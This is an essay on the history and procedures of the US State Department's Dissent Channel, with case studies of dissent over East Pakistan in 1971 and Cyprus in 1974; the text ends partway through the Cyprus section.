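# The US State Department Dissent Channel as a way around filtered advice

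## Why the State Department created a channel for dissent

The Dissent Channel is the US State Department's formal procedure for sending disagreement over foreign policy to the Secretary of State and a few other senior officials. Diplomats can use it without the approval of an ambassador or any other superior, and the department promises not to punish them for doing so. The Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary's own policy office, receives, distributes and answers each message. The department built the procedure in stages in 1971 and 1972, during the Vietnam War. The department historian Sara Berndt and the diplomat Holly Holzer, who once oversaw the channel, count 404 messages in the department's retired files (*The State Department Dissent Channel*). The procedure is an example of a bypass channel, a protected route for a subordinate to reach a leader without the approval of those in between.

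### How a hierarchy filters advice

No Secretary of State can read everything the department produces. In December 1968 Richard Pedersen, about to become the department's counselor, counted the people who reported directly to the Secretary: seven at the under-secretary level, fourteen assistant secretaries and probably a dozen others. He concluded in a memorandum, published in the U.S. Department of State's document collection *Managing the Department of State* (2006), that the Secretary needed "effective intermediate screening". But he opposed a popular proposal to put one career officer in charge of the department, partly because that officer would in effect have to filter everything before it reached the Secretary.

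A filter is any person, office or system that decides what a leader sees and in what form. For example, a junior diplomat at a consulate might write a report, which a supervisor edits. Other offices with a stake in the subject normally have to approve it, a step called clearance, and each can ask for changes. The embassy then decides whether to send the report to Washington as a cable, an official message between a post and the department. Someone there summarizes it in a paragraph of a memorandum or ignores it. One veteran desk officer, responsible for a single country, told the journalist Kai Bird that when an officer gets busy the embassy cables "just are not read" (Bird (1984), in *Dissent in the Foreign Service*). The officer said that what made a difference was an action memo with a yes or no box for a policy-maker to check.

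A report from South Vietnam in 1974 went through most of these steps. That March someone mortared a school at Cai Lay, and a demonstration abruptly ended the official investigation. An American political officer on temporary duty wrote that local South Vietnamese officials had probably permitted the demonstration, or even planned it. The consulate general in Can Tho softened the wording but left the meaning mostly intact. The embassy in Saigon cut the section when it relayed the report to Washington. Some weeks later the embassy sent a follow-up summary asserting that the South Vietnamese had spared no effort to make the investigation succeed.

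The story comes from the U.S. Department of State's *Dissent Message*, which the officer sent from Belgrade that September. It is one side's account, and the officer conceded that the ambassador might have been giving the Secretary a fuller picture in private. The department replied that policy-makers could also draw on extensive press coverage and a large number of visitors to Vietnam. That is a reasonable point about the total supply of information, but it doesn't address the loss of a particular finding on its way to policy-makers. The most useful part of the message seems to us to be the officer's more general observation that superiors took optimistic appraisals at face value but demanded careful documentation for anything unfavorable. Such a double standard will bias reporting toward optimism even if nobody lies.

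Career incentives also discourage dissent. Andrew Scott, writing in The Foreign Service Journal (1970), pointed out that an officer who does badly in the internal competition suffers personally, while everyone shares the blame when the whole organization fails. He also reported that junior officers at a 1966 workshop had listed the department's problems, including the suppression of ideas from the lower levels and a fear of criticism and retaliation that inhibited dissent.

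### Vietnam, the Open Forum and Macomber's task forces

That fear went back to the 1950s, when the State Department, under pressure from Senator Joseph McCarthy and his supporters, fired or sidelined hundreds of employees, some of them for expressing nonconforming views or reporting unwelcome information. The former diplomat Harry Kopp argues that this left the Foreign Service with a habit of self-censorship (Kopp, in *The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service*).

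Vietnam then gave officers a great deal to be silent about. Lars Hydle, who served in the Saigon embassy in 1967, recalled that the political section continually reworked reports to make the South Vietnamese government look less bad. His superiors warned him that negative reports might leak and damage the policy. According to the journalist David Halberstam, whom Kopp cites, the suppression itself encouraged leaks, because reporters could get the news out when official channels would not. Other officers simply left. By one count 266 Foreign Service officers, as career American diplomats are called, resigned in 1968 alone, and four-fifths of them were junior. (Not all of them need have left over the war.)

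In 1967, Secretary of State Dean Rusk made a first attempt at an outlet for dissent by giving official status to the Open Forum, a volunteer group of younger officers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"*, its task was to bring "new or alternative policy recommendations" to him and his senior staff. The Open Forum later pressed for a stronger dissent procedure, and the department eventually made the forum's chair responsible for monitoring the Dissent Channel, a duty set out in the department's rulebook, the *Foreign Affairs Manual*.

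Rusk's successor, William Rogers, also said he favored "well thought out dissent", and left the management of the department largely to William Macomber, the Deputy Under Secretary for Administration. Macomber opened a reform program with a speech on 14 January 1970. The department then set up 13 task forces, staffed by about 250 professionals, most of them from its own ranks. One task force covered creativity and another covered openness.

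The creativity group came closest to inventing the Dissent Channel. Government Executive's *Decades of Dissent* reports that the group found the existing ways of getting ideas to top decision-makers inadequate. Officials felt that nobody was hearing their views on Vietnam, and some feared reprisals if they spoke out. The group concluded that the department needed a new channel for "adversary" viewpoints. Macomber sent Rogers the final reports, 610 pages with some 500 recommendations, on 20 November 1970. One recommendation was to establish the general principle that officers were free to submit a dissenting statement.

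### The letter against the invasion of Cambodia

By then a much more public dissent had overtaken the task forces. On 30 April 1970 President Richard Nixon announced that he was sending American troops into Cambodia. A group of State Department employees wrote to Rogers to object, and someone leaked the letter to the press while it was being circulated for more signatures.

Later accounts disagree on both the date and the number of signers. The historian Hannah Gurman dates the letter to April 1970 and counts 20 Foreign Service officers as signers (Gurman (2011), in *Dissent in the Kissinger Era*). The Nation's *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel* gives the same date and number. Bird says 50 junior officers wrote on the eve of the invasion. Berndt and Holzer give a date of November 1970 and more than 50 signers. Kopp also says April, but counts about 250 employees, 50 of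 them Foreign Service officers.

The protest letter dates from between 30 April and 11 May 1970, most likely from the first days of May, and two documents from the time rule out November. An editorial in the June 1970 issue of The Foreign Service Journal places the protest after the President's decision. It also prints a letter that the diplomats' professional association sent Nixon on 11 May, assuring him of the Foreign Service's loyalty because the association expected press coverage to suggest otherwise. The FBI (1970) wrote to Nixon the same day about a conversation in which the veteran diplomat Averell Harriman asked an ambassador whether he was one of the 250 State Department people who had signed a protest.

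The best estimate is about 250 signers, of whom about 50 were Foreign Service officers. The FBI's figure is only a secondhand report of Harriman's remark, but it matches Kopp's total, and Kopp's breakdown explains why other writers give 50. Neither document from May and June 1970 supports the figure of 20, which may refer to a smaller group or an earlier draft.

Nixon was furious and telephoned U. Alexis Johnson, the department's senior official for political affairs, in the middle of the night to demand that he fire the signers at once. Johnson later said that he had put the President off, and the signers kept their jobs, although Berndt and Holzer describe intense pressure to silence them. *The Macomber Era, 1969-73* (The Foreign Service Journal, 2003) instead credits John Irwin, later Deputy Secretary, with resisting a presidential demand to discipline officers who had protested against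 the war. Irwin did not join the department until 21 September 1970, so if he did resist such a demand, it was probably over a later protest.

The White House remained concerned about loyalty. On 14 May Nixon's chief of staff passed on the President's request for a list of "who our friends and opponents are in the Foreign Service", according to U.S. Department of State documents. The letter cannot have been the only cause, since a memorandum proposing to replace unsympathetic officials had reached Nixon in April. Still, a diplomat deciding whether to sign that spring had good reason to worry about the consequences.

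Kopp says that the letter produced the Dissent Channel. David Langbart, an archivist at the National Archives, disagrees. He calls the channel a direct outgrowth of the management reforms and gives Vietnam a lesser part (Langbart (2017), in *The Dissent Channel of the Department of State*). The chronology supports Langbart on the origin of the idea, because Macomber had opened his reform three and a half months before the invasion. But we suspect that the letter strongly influenced the channel's form, particularly the department's insistence on privacy.

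### Three founding steps

The State Department took the first step on 23 February 1971, when it told officers in Management Reform Bulletin No. 9 that those who could not concur in a report or recommendation were "free to submit a dissenting statement without fear of pressure or penalty". A new section of the Foreign Affairs Manual carried the same policy. Neither text used the name "Dissent Channel". More importantly, the department had not yet said who could dissent, where to send a dissent, or what the recipient had to do with it. These rules were still missing in April 1971, when diplomats in East Pakistan relied on the new right to send what many writers call the first Dissent Channel message.

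On 4 November 1971, the department sent a telegram to all diplomatic and consular posts explaining how to submit a dissent. Langbart identifies this telegram as the first announcement of the channel. In it, the department stressed that all expressions of dissent should remain, "at least in the first instance, in-house". Within three weeks, the New York Times suggested that the channel's real purpose was to curb leaks, an early form of the charge that the department built it to contain dissent.

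The Open Forum's chair had a different complaint, that the instructions did not require the department to do anything with a dissent it received. The Open Forum wanted a designated office to distribute each message to a small group of senior officials and respond to its recommendations. Rogers partly met this demand on 15 December 1971 by giving the job to the Policy and Coordination Staff, the forerunner of today's Policy Planning Staff.

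The department formally created the channel on 8 April 1972, when it sent all posts a further message clarifying how to submit a dissent and explaining how Washington would handle it. The department's May 1972 newsletter gives that date as the channel's official beginning.

Most accounts nevertheless date the channel to 1971, usually because of a change to the rulebook. A short history in The Foreign Service Journal (2011), for example, dates it from the revision that gave officers an explicit freedom to dissent. The East Pakistan message and the first instructions also date from 1971. That year is correct for the right to dissent, but the working procedure, with an office responsible for replying, was not complete until April 1972. The choice of date also affects which message counts as the first. Bird, who counts no dissents in 1971, names Jack Perry's protest against the Christmas 1972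 bombing of North Vietnam.

### Six stages of reach

The Open Forum's complaint points to a difficulty in judging any bypass channel. A message can be sent safely and still have no effect, and it can fail at several points along the way. Asking whether a dissent "worked" doesn't distinguish between these points, so the six stages below list them separately.

| Stage | What has to happen | What would count as evidence |
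|---|---|---|
| Sent | The author submits the message and it leaves the post or office | A dated cable or memo |
| Delivered | The message reaches the office of the leader it addresses | A distribution list or an official's confirmation |
| Read | The leader personally reads it, rather than hearing of it from an aide | The leader's own statement, notes on the text, or a witness |
| Answered | The author receives a reply that deals with the argument | The reply; a bare acknowledgement does not count |
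| Weighed in the decision | Those making the decision consider the argument while they can still choose differently | Minutes, memoirs or testimony |
| Acted on | The decision changes, at least in part, because of the message | A change of policy, with some reason to credit the dissent |

The stages usually come in this order, but a message can skip one. The Policy Planning Staff can answer a dissent that the Secretary has never read. The Secretary can also read a dissent carefully when the decision belongs to the President, who has not seen it. The last stage is the hardest to establish, since a government may do what a dissenter recommended for other reasons.

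The Cambodia letter shows how uneven the results of dissent can be without a formal channel. The protest reached the President within days, which few dissent messages do. But he had already announced the invasion, and the letter came to him as a disciplinary matter. He wanted to decide whether to fire the people who had signed it.

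## How a dissent message travels

The rules for a dissent message are in 2 FAM 070, a short chapter of the Foreign Affairs Manual. The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), the chapter's version of 25 April 1998, lays out the whole procedure, and later documents confirm most of it. An economic officer at an American embassy might believe, for example, that new sanctions will strengthen the government they target, while her ambassador supports the sanctions and doesn't want the embassy to report otherwise.

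### Who may write, and about what

The officer can use the channel because she is a US citizen and a regular employee of the State Department. In 1998 the channel was also open to American employees of the Agency for International Development (USAID), the Information Agency and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and to retired staff whom the department or any of these agencies had rehired. Contractors, other retirees and foreign nationals could not use it.

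The citizenship rule excludes most of the people who work for the department. In 2017 the Congressional Research Service counted 13,800 Foreign Service employees, 11,200 civil servants and 50,400 locally employed staff, who were mostly citizens of the host countries and made up about two-thirds of the total. Many local staff know the country better than the Americans, who move on after a few years. In the example, a local economist at the embassy might have found the evidence against the sanctions but could not sign the message. The exclusion is understandable because a dissent can contain classified material, but it keeps a good deal of expertise from the Secretary.

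The message must also concern "substantive foreign policy". Complaints about management or personnel don't qualify unless they bear significantly on policy. Employees report fraud, waste or violations of law to the Office of Inspector General, the department's internal investigator, and challenge a document's classification through another procedure.

These limits were looser at first. Early messages also raised management problems, waste and fraud, according to Berndt and Holzer, and the channel narrowed as employees gained other outlets, including the Inspector General's office in 1986 and the whistleblower laws. In March 1973, the State Department (1973) sent a full reply to an employee who had dissented over the release of documents marked "Limited Official Use", a subject at least close to the classification disputes that the 1998 rules exclude.

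Nothing in the rules confines officers to the policy of their own post, as the 1974 message from Belgrade about Vietnam illustrates.

### Ordinary channels first

The department treats the channel as a last resort. Under the 1998 rules, employees and their supervisors should make "every effort" to settle or report a disagreement through normal communications first. Authors should also make sure no other channel is available. The officer should therefore argue her case to her section chief and the ambassador, and ask them to include it in the embassy's regular reporting. A neighboring chapter of the manual, the State Department's *Post Organization* (2026), encourages candid debate within a mission so that its members can reach a consensus "without appeals to the Department".

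Offices in Washington already had a way to register disagreement when they cleared one another's proposals. Under the manual's clearance rules, as the State Department (1977) revised them, two offices that could not settle a disagreement informally had to take it to the official above them both. The office handling the proposal had to forward the other's memorandum of dissent, or the dissenting office could instead ask to make its case to that official in person. But these rules did little for someone whose own boss disagreed with her, because the office's memorandum would contain the boss's opinion.

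According to The Foreign Service Journal (2017), the State Department intended the Dissent Channel for individual employees who were working on an issue and could not get their views through regular channels.

The last-resort rule probably helps keep the number of messages small. Berndt and Holzer report an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017, few enough for a Secretary to read them all. But the rule also delays messages, although Holzer accepts that an officer may sometimes use the channel early when timing is essential. It also makes the author easier to identify. If she has spent a month arguing against the sanctions in staff meetings, her superiors will easily guess that she wrote the dissent.

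An officer who is unsure whether her case qualifies can consult the Policy Planning Staff in confidence. The same office may reject a message that doesn't meet the criteria, so the channel has a small filter of its own, though one outside the embassy's chain of command. Rejecting a message because of its subject is fairly straightforward, but deciding whether ordinary channels were closed to the author takes judgment. The 1998 chapter provides no appeal against a rejection, although an author who suspects misconduct can complain to the Inspector General.

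### From the embassy to the Secretary

A dissent message requires no clearance. The department encourages authors to discuss their views with supervisors and show them the text, but doesn't oblige them to. An officer who sends a cable from an embassy still needs the embassy's leaders to release it. The chief of mission (usually the ambassador) or the head of a consulate must authorize prompt transmission of any dissent message they receive, but can delegate the task.

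Authorizing a dissent message doesn't imply agreement with it. The ambassador stays in charge of the embassy's communications but can't edit or stop a dissent message. The U.S. Department of State airgram that carried the Vietnam dissent, for example, names the Belgrade embassy as its sender and opens by explaining that it transmits a dissenting view from a member of the staff.

An author can also write a memorandum, the natural choice for someone who works in Washington. In either form, the author has to put "Dissent Channel" in the subject line. Without that label, the message may reach the wrong people, arrive late or lose its confidentiality. The channel is confidential but not anonymous, because the standard format includes the author's name and so shows the Secretary and the other recipients who disagrees with them.

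The Policy Planning Staff must distribute each message immediately to five people:

- the Secretary of State
- the Deputy Secretary
- the Under Secretary for Political Affairs, the department's third-ranking official
- the Executive Secretary, who manages the flow of paper to the Secretary
- the chair of the Open Forum

If the author works for another eligible agency, the head of that agency gets a copy too. The director of the Policy Planning Staff may also send the message to other senior department officials, to inform them or to get their help with a reply, but should consider the sensitivity of the message and the author's wishes. According to the Congressional Research Service, an author can ask for a wider or narrower distribution. Nobody else may pass the message on without the director's authorization.

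In an acknowledgement from the early 1970s, apparently for the dissent about "Limited Official Use" documents, the department told the author that copies had gone to the Secretary, the Executive Secretary, the Open Forum's chair, the Legal Adviser and the Assistant Secretary for Public Affairs. The last two were the obvious officials to consult about releasing documents. The department also commended the author for using the channel.

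### The reply

The director of the Policy Planning Staff must acknowledge a message within two working days. A substantive reply should "normally" follow within 30 to 60 working days. The director's staff drafts the reply and clears it with the chair of the Open Forum, who checks that the department has followed its own regulations. The director can also clear the draft with other senior officials.

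So the reply goes through clearance, even though the dissent did not. For the dissent on sanctions, the director would probably consult the bureau that administers them, which has the relevant facts and an obvious interest in defending the policy. The author is more likely to get an accurate statement of the department's position than a reconsideration of the question.

Whether 12 weeks is too long depends on the kind of dissent. Berndt and Holzer sort the messages into three broad groups: objections to an entire policy, objections to a particular action or to how the department carries out a policy, and appeals to the leadership to reconsider a decision before it is final. An objection to decades of support for an authoritarian ally can wait three months for an answer, but an appeal against an imminent decision usually can't. The rules don't require anyone to postpone the decision until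 the reply is ready. Embassy staff in Kabul who sent a dissent in July 2021 could not count on a full reply before the city fell a month later.

But the deadline applies only to the answer. The Secretary should receive the message at once and can act on it the same day.

### The protections and who enforces them

Because authors sign their messages, their safety depends on what recipients and supervisors do with the information. The 1998 rules contain four main protections.

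| Protection | What the rules require | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | The embassy or consulate must send the message promptly | The chief of mission is responsible; the Inspector General can investigate deliberate delay |
| Confidentiality | Only authorized recipients may learn the author's name or the contents | The Policy Planning Staff controls distribution; the Inspector General investigates disclosures |
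| Fair evaluations | Supervisors may not criticize an author for using the channel, or base a poor rating on opinions in the message | The author can file a grievance or complain to the Inspector General |
| Freedom from reprisal | Employees who retaliate face discipline, from a reprimand to dismissal, and in rare cases criminal penalties | The Inspector General investigates and recommends action; senior officers of the department or agency decide |

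The chair of the Open Forum monitors the whole procedure but has no power to punish anyone.

The rule on evaluations matters because promotion in the Foreign Service depends heavily on annual written reports. It bars indirect comments as well as direct ones, so the ambassador could not write that the officer had shown poor judgment about sanctions if he based that on her dissent. But he could write a lukewarm report that never mentions the subject, and a ban on particular comments does little to prevent that.

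A dissenter who suspects reprisal reports it to the Inspector General and sends a copy to the director of the Policy Planning Staff, who then informs the Under Secretary for Management and the chair of the Open Forum. The Inspector General's office investigates in consultation with the Policy Planning Staff. This arrangement makes sense when the accused is an ambassador overseas, but it is more awkward when the accused works close to the Secretary, because the Secretary's own staff helps to handle the complaint. The Inspector General can't impose a penalty, and some diplomats still fear that dissent will damage their careers.

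The department says dissent messages must stay confidential for employees to be candid. The American Conservative's *Blinken's Breach of Faith* quotes Wayne Merry, a former diplomat who wanted a copy of his own 1994 dissent. The department told him that releasing the messages "would inhibit the willingness of Department personnel" to use the channel. But in 2023 a House committee chairman won access to the Kabul message for his panel after threatening to hold the Secretary of State in contempt. A dissenter can therefore rely on the department's promise to discipline employees who leak, but not on permanent secrecy.

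Even so, the channel protects an officer far more than a newspaper article would. Under the State Department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026), an employee who wants to publish an article about current foreign policy must first submit it for review, even if writing as a private citizen. The review can take 15 working days, and in rare cases the department can prohibit publication. Approval doesn't shield the author from discipline. Messages through the "internal dissent channel" are exempt from this review.

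### What has changed since 1998

The procedure changed little over the next two decades. In *State Dissent Channel 2016 (2017 partial)*, a public records request from March 2017, Best (2017) quotes the channel's purpose in the same words as the 1998 chapter. That April, the Congressional Research Service described the same deadlines and division of work among the Policy Planning Staff, the Open Forum and the Inspector General.

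There were two differences. Only employees of the State Department and USAID could still use the channel, because the State Department had absorbed the other two agencies. The Congressional Research Service also omitted the Executive Secretary from its list of recipients, but it described only who receives messages "in general", so the omission may be a simplification rather than a change in the rules.

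The Trump administration has since dismantled USAID, which leaves the State Department's own employees as the channel's main users. The department kept the right to dissent in its 2026 rules. Its chapter on post organization, revised on 15 April 2026, restates the 1971 promise to dissenters, names the Dissent Channel and refers readers to 2 FAM 070. The department also rewrote its chapter on public communications in January 2026 and revised it on 2 September, keeping the exemption for internal dissent. Neither chapter repeats the distribution list or the deadlines, so the evidence that those details remain in force is weaker.

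The position of the two offices behind the channel is also less clear. The State Department's *Office of the Secretary of State (S)* (2025), revised on 8 April 2025, replaced its descriptions of the Open Forum and the Policy Planning Staff with a note that each section was "currently under review". It did the same with most of the chapter, including the Secretary's own responsibilities, so the notes are poor evidence of a plan to weaken dissent in particular. But the 1998 rules cited this part of the manual for the Open Forum chair's duty to monitor the channel, and the 2025 revision does not describe that duty.

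Changes to the disciplinary rules could also affect dissenters. The Foreign Service Journal's *FAM Changes* (2026) reports that the diplomats' professional association, which has lost its union status, had counted 43 substantive changes to the personnel volume since early 2025. The department made them without officially consulting the association. One change dropped the standard of "like penalties for similar actions". A dissenter punished for an unrelated lapse may now find it harder to argue that colleagues received lighter penalties, which is one of the usual ways to expose a reprisal.

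The Secretary can make such changes because the channel rests on the Secretary's general authority to manage the department. The 1998 chapter cites no law that specifically requires a Dissent Channel. The U.S. Code does require the Secretary to report significant changes to the manual to Congress every 180 days, with a side-by-side comparison. That requirement began after a December 2021 law and runs for about eight years. The reports would alert Congress if a Secretary weakened the channel, but would not prevent the Secretary from doing so.

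### Where the route ends

The rules assign someone a duty at only three of the six stages of reach. The chief of mission must ensure that the message is sent, and the Policy Planning Staff must deliver it and answer it. The Secretary has no explicit duty to read it. Secretary Antony Blinken said in October 2021 that he was reading and responding to every dissent, but this was his own practice and a successor could drop it.

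The department promises "serious, high-level review", which comes close to a duty to weigh the argument. Nobody has to change the policy, which is reasonable because elected and appointed leaders are entitled to reject advice. But the rules contain no test of whether a review was serious, and nobody has to record who considered the message or explain to the author how it affected a decision. An author who receives a polite refusal therefore can't tell whether the Secretary considered her argument and disagreed or never saw it.

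The route also ends at the Secretary. The distribution list includes no one from the White House or the National Security Council, the President's forum for foreign policy decisions, although the President often makes the final decision on sanctions and the use of force. If the officer persuades the Secretary, he still has to take her argument to the President and defend it against the President's other advisers. If she doesn't persuade him, she can't take it further through the channel. This is understandable, since a Secretary would have little incentive to maintain a procedure that let his staff appeal over his head. But the Secretary can still filter what reaches the President, even though the channel bypasses every filter below him.

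The Policy Planning Staff writes the replies for a similar reason. It has a mandate to encourage "innovation and creativity", and it is separate from the regional bureaus that run policy from day to day, so it should be less defensive than they are. But it works for the Secretary, and its director may have a personal stake in the policy being criticized.

Jeremy Lewin, the director until late October 2026, had earlier played a central part in dismantling USAID, so an employee who objected to its closure during his tenure would have had to address her dissent to someone who had helped carry it out. Hindustan Times' *State Department legal adviser latest among high-level departures before Democrats take control* reports that Lewin lost the post after colleagues criticized him for overstepping his role. He denied being fired and said he had planned his resignation, according to IBTimes UK's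 *Trump's State Department Hit by Exodus of Six Senior Officials Since October* (2026).

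## East Pakistan, Cyprus and Bosnia: warnings from 1971 to 1995

In April 1971 American diplomats in East Pakistan protested against their government's silence over mass killings, and the Secretary of State helped to keep their dissent from the President. Three years later an officer in Washington predicted a coup in Cyprus and a Turkish invasion. In the 1990s a group of officials asked for military action in Bosnia, and several of them resigned when they didn't get it.

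### East Pakistan, 1971

Pakistan then had two wings, separated by India, and the army and most of the political power were in the West. *The Tilt* (Gandhi, 2002), a collection of declassified documents, recounts that the Awami League, the main party of the Bengali East, won 167 of that wing's 169 seats in the election of December 1970, which gave it a majority in the whole National Assembly. General Yahya Khan, the military ruler, postponed the assembly. On 25 March 1971 his army moved against the Awami League and began killing Bengalis in large numbers.

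Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka (then spelled Dacca), reported the killings almost daily. On 28 March he described a "reign of terror" and said there was growing evidence that soldiers were singling out Awami League supporters and Hindus. Two days later he passed on an American's account of troops shooting university students in their rooms, or in groups as they left the building. On 31 March he estimated that between 4,000 and 6,000 people had died. One of his officers had heard a shot about every ten seconds for half an hour.

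Most of this reached Washington. Samuel Hoskinson of the National Security Council staff wrote to Henry Kissinger, the President's national security adviser, about the "reign of terror" on the day Blood first used the phrase. Rogers, the Secretary of State, repeated Blood's estimate of the dead in a memorandum to Nixon on 3 April, which the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XI* reproduces. He also mentioned the damage to the university and to Hindu settlements, but cautioned that reports conflicted and first-hand evidence was scarce. The consulate was therefore objecting mainly to what the government was doing with the information.

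On 6 April, members of the consulate, the aid mission and the US information office in Dhaka sent a cable headed "Dissent From U.S. Policy Toward East Pakistan" (*Telegram From the Consulate General in Dacca to the Department of State*). The signers cited Macomber's task force proposals on openness to justify writing. They accused the US government of failing to denounce the suppression of democracy or the atrocities, and of placating the West Pakistani authorities instead of acting forcefully to protect American citizens. The US government treated the conflict as Pakistan's internal affair, but the signers rejected this view because "unfortunately the overworked term genocide is applicable".

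The cable contained no detailed recommendations, which the signers promised to send separately. A second cable on 10 April challenged the legitimacy of martial law in the East. Joseph Farland, the American ambassador in Islamabad, said the consulate favored sanctions. *Memorandum From Harold Saunders and Samuel Hoskinson of the National Security Council* summarized what this would involve: public condemnation of the army's actions, suspension of all military sales and existing economic commitments, and a private warning to Yahya that he was courting national suicide.

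Blood added his own argument, based on American interests. He expected the Bengalis to win and establish an independent Bangladesh, and he thought it foolish to alienate them through "one-sided support to the likely loser".

#### How many people signed

Accounts differ on the number of signers. Berndt and Holzer say seven members of the consulate staff sent the message. *Our Government Has Evidenced Moral Bankruptcy* (2014), published by ADST, an association that collects diplomats' oral histories, says Blood sent it with 29 colleagues.

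The correct number of signers is 20, because the cable lists 20 names, and Blood's isn't one of them. He wrote that he shared the signers' views and supported their right to dissent, but didn't think it appropriate to sign while he was in charge of the post.

The other figures probably come from a separate letter that nine officials in Washington wrote to Rogers the same day to associate themselves with the cable. Seven were South Asia specialists in the regional bureau, one worked in the department's intelligence bureau and one for the aid agency. The seven specialists may account for the lower count, and the 20 signers and nine supporters together make 29.

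#### What Rogers and Kissinger did with it

The cable reached the department soon after 5 a.m. Washington time. By 9:35 Rogers was on the phone with Kissinger, who hadn't seen it. Rogers called it "miserable" and "inexcusable", and complained that the consulate had distributed it so widely that it would probably leak. Kissinger predicted that it would get to Senator Edward Kennedy. The department was already trying to retrieve copies, and it added a distribution restriction that the consulate had not requested.

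Both men were also skeptical of the accusation itself. Rogers said there were pictures of East Pakistanis murdering people, and Kissinger recalled an earlier report of 1,000 bodies, when nobody could then find even 20. Kissinger said he would keep the cable from Nixon for the next two days, until after the President's speech on Southeast Asia. Rogers said he would appreciate that, and Kissinger confirmed that he would not pass the cable on.

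The department replied on 7 April, far faster than later rules would require. Joseph Sisco, the assistant secretary for the region, drafted the reply and Rogers approved it. Sisco noted that reports of atrocities conflicted. He denied that the department had been silent and listed its spokesman's statements since 26 March. One expressed concern about loss of life and hardship, but none dealt with the atrocities that the Dhaka consulate had reported, so the reply addressed the signers' main charge without really rebutting it.

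On the same day, Rogers told Nixon that it was time to "re-examine our basic stance toward Pakistan" and ordered an urgent review. The dissenters may have hurried the review along, but they can't take sole credit for it. Rogers had already warned Nixon on 3 April of difficult decisions ahead. Farland had also suggested a review on 6 April, and his embassy had put forward its own proposal to express serious concern.

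Nixon had heard of the protest by 12 April, when Kissinger told him in the Oval Office that "the Dacca consulate is in open rebellion". Like the Cambodia letter a year earlier, the dissent came to him as a problem of discipline. The two men went on to discuss the policy but treated the case for pressure on Pakistan as the view of people who opposed the Vietnam War. Nixon thought it would be "a hell of a mistake" to get involved in another civil war. Kissinger said that cutting off aid would infuriate the West Pakistanis, and that the Bengalis would move to the left anyway.

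#### What reached the President as a choice

Other officials largely agreed with Blood's forecast. On 9 April Kissinger asked a meeting of senior officials whether anyone believed West Pakistan could regain complete control of the country, and nobody did. Farland's embassy also expected the army to end up in a "hopeless morass". But ten days after the meeting, General Robert Cushman of the CIA reported that the Bengali forces were disintegrating, and Kissinger admitted he had not thought 30,000 men could subdue 75 million. The army's progress made waiting look safer, although most officials still expected Pakistan to break up eventually.

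On 28 April Kissinger gave Nixon three options, one of which was unqualified support for Yahya. The other two appear below, beside the sanctions policy that Farland attributed to the consulate.

| | Sanctions, the consulate's preference | "Neutrality", which Nixon rejected | Help toward a settlement, which Nixon chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public position | Condemn the army's actions | No condemnation proposed | No condemnation proposed |
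| Arms | Suspend all military sales | Defer ammunition, lethal equipment and its spare parts | Hold controversial items, but ship enough to avoid the impression of a cutoff |
| Economic aid | Suspend existing commitments and delay talks on new ones until policy toward the East changes | Delay further aid until Pakistan has a satisfactory and equitable development plan | Support emergency help while encouraging negotiations |

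By the time the dissenters' position was presented to the President as an option, it no longer included their central demand, a public condemnation. Kissinger recommended the third option and described the second on the approval form as "neutrality which in effect leans toward the East". Nixon chose the third and wrote underneath, "To all hands. Don't squeeze Yahya at this time", underlining "Don't" three times. Kissinger had suggested such a note.

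#### The secret channel to China

The signers in Dhaka did not know that Yahya was carrying messages between Nixon and the Chinese government. Kissinger made his secret trip to China that July. In his memoirs, quoted by State Department historians, he defended the administration's public silence as necessary to protect "our sole channel to China", but conceded that "there was some merit to the charge of moral insensitivity".

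The explanation is partly convincing. In August Nixon wrote to Yahya by hand to thank him for arranging the contacts, and the State Department's own editors conclude that concern for the opening influenced his response to the crisis. But Kissinger had an obvious interest in presenting the policy as necessary for a great diplomatic success, and on 12 April he had given other reasons for it. In June, Gandhi's documents show, he told the ambassador to India that Nixon had "a special feeling for President Yahya". Kissinger said that one couldn't make policy on that basis, "but it is a fact of life".

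Secrecy limits any bypass channel. The signers could not answer an argument they had never heard, and the department could not have included it in a reply even if Rogers had wanted to. The signers' evidence about the killings was still relevant, since it showed the human toll of the China policy. Only someone who knew about both the killings and the policy could weigh them, and very few people did.

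#### What happened afterwards

Nixon ordered Blood's transfer from Dhaka because of the cable. The diplomats' association gave Blood an award for dissent that same year, and his career continued, but he never became an ambassador.

On 6 April, Farland told Washington that members of his mission had a right to express their views. But on 21 April, in a private message to Kissinger that the State Department has since published, he described a "full-scale revolt" in Dhaka and called the consulate's reporting "tendentious to an extreme". Kissinger had asked for his assessment on the President's behalf two days earlier. The ambassador could therefore criticize his subordinates privately to the White House, and they had no way to respond.

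The war drove about ten million people out of the country, according to ADST. India intervened in December, Pakistan's forces in the East surrendered and Bangladesh became independent, as Blood had predicted. Washington formally cut off military aid to Pakistan, one of the measures in the sanctions option, but it also cut off military aid to India. In December Nixon and Kissinger discussed getting American fighter planes to Pakistan through third countries. The formal cutoff is therefore poor evidence that the dissenters had prevailed.

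Berndt and Holzer accept that the cable did not change policy, but say it built support within the department and helped to create the Dissent Channel. They may understate how much support already existed, since the nine officials in Washington wrote on the day the cable arrived. Their claim about the Dissent Channel is plausible, although the reform was well under way by then. Rogers's fear of a leak may also have reinforced the department's insistence on privacy.

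The cable reached the fourth stage, meaning that it was answered. Rogers clearly knew what it said, and his department replied within a day. The published documents don't show that Nixon ever read the cable or considered its moral argument. He did consider an option that leaned toward East Pakistan, so the cable arguably reached the fifth stage, but that option came out of a wider review.

### Cyprus, 1974

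Cyprus had a Greek majority and a Turkish minority, and both Greece and Turkey claimed a right to intervene there. By early 1974 Brigadier Dimitrios Ioannidis, the head of the military police, controlled the junta that ruled Greece. He detested the president of Cyprus, Archbishop Makarios.

Thomas Boyatt, who ran the State Department's Cyprus desk and had served in the embassy in Nicosia, warned that spring that the junta might try to overthrow Makarios and that Turkey would respond by invading. To prevent this, he wanted the United States to tell Ioannidis directly and unambiguously that it opposed a coup.

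These early warnings went through ordinary channels and led the department to instruct Henry Tasca, the ambassador in Athens, to make American opposition known. But Ioannidis held no senior government post and dealt with the Americans mainly through the CIA. Tasca did not share Boyatt's alarm and conveyed the concern to other Greek officials instead. In Vietnam, advice had been filtered on its way up, whereas Boyatt's advice reached people who could issue an instruction but was weakened when that instruction was carried out.

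The junta overthrew Makarios on 15 July 1974. Turkey invaded five days later, launched a second offensive in August and took more than a third of the island. The junta collapsed within days of the first landing.

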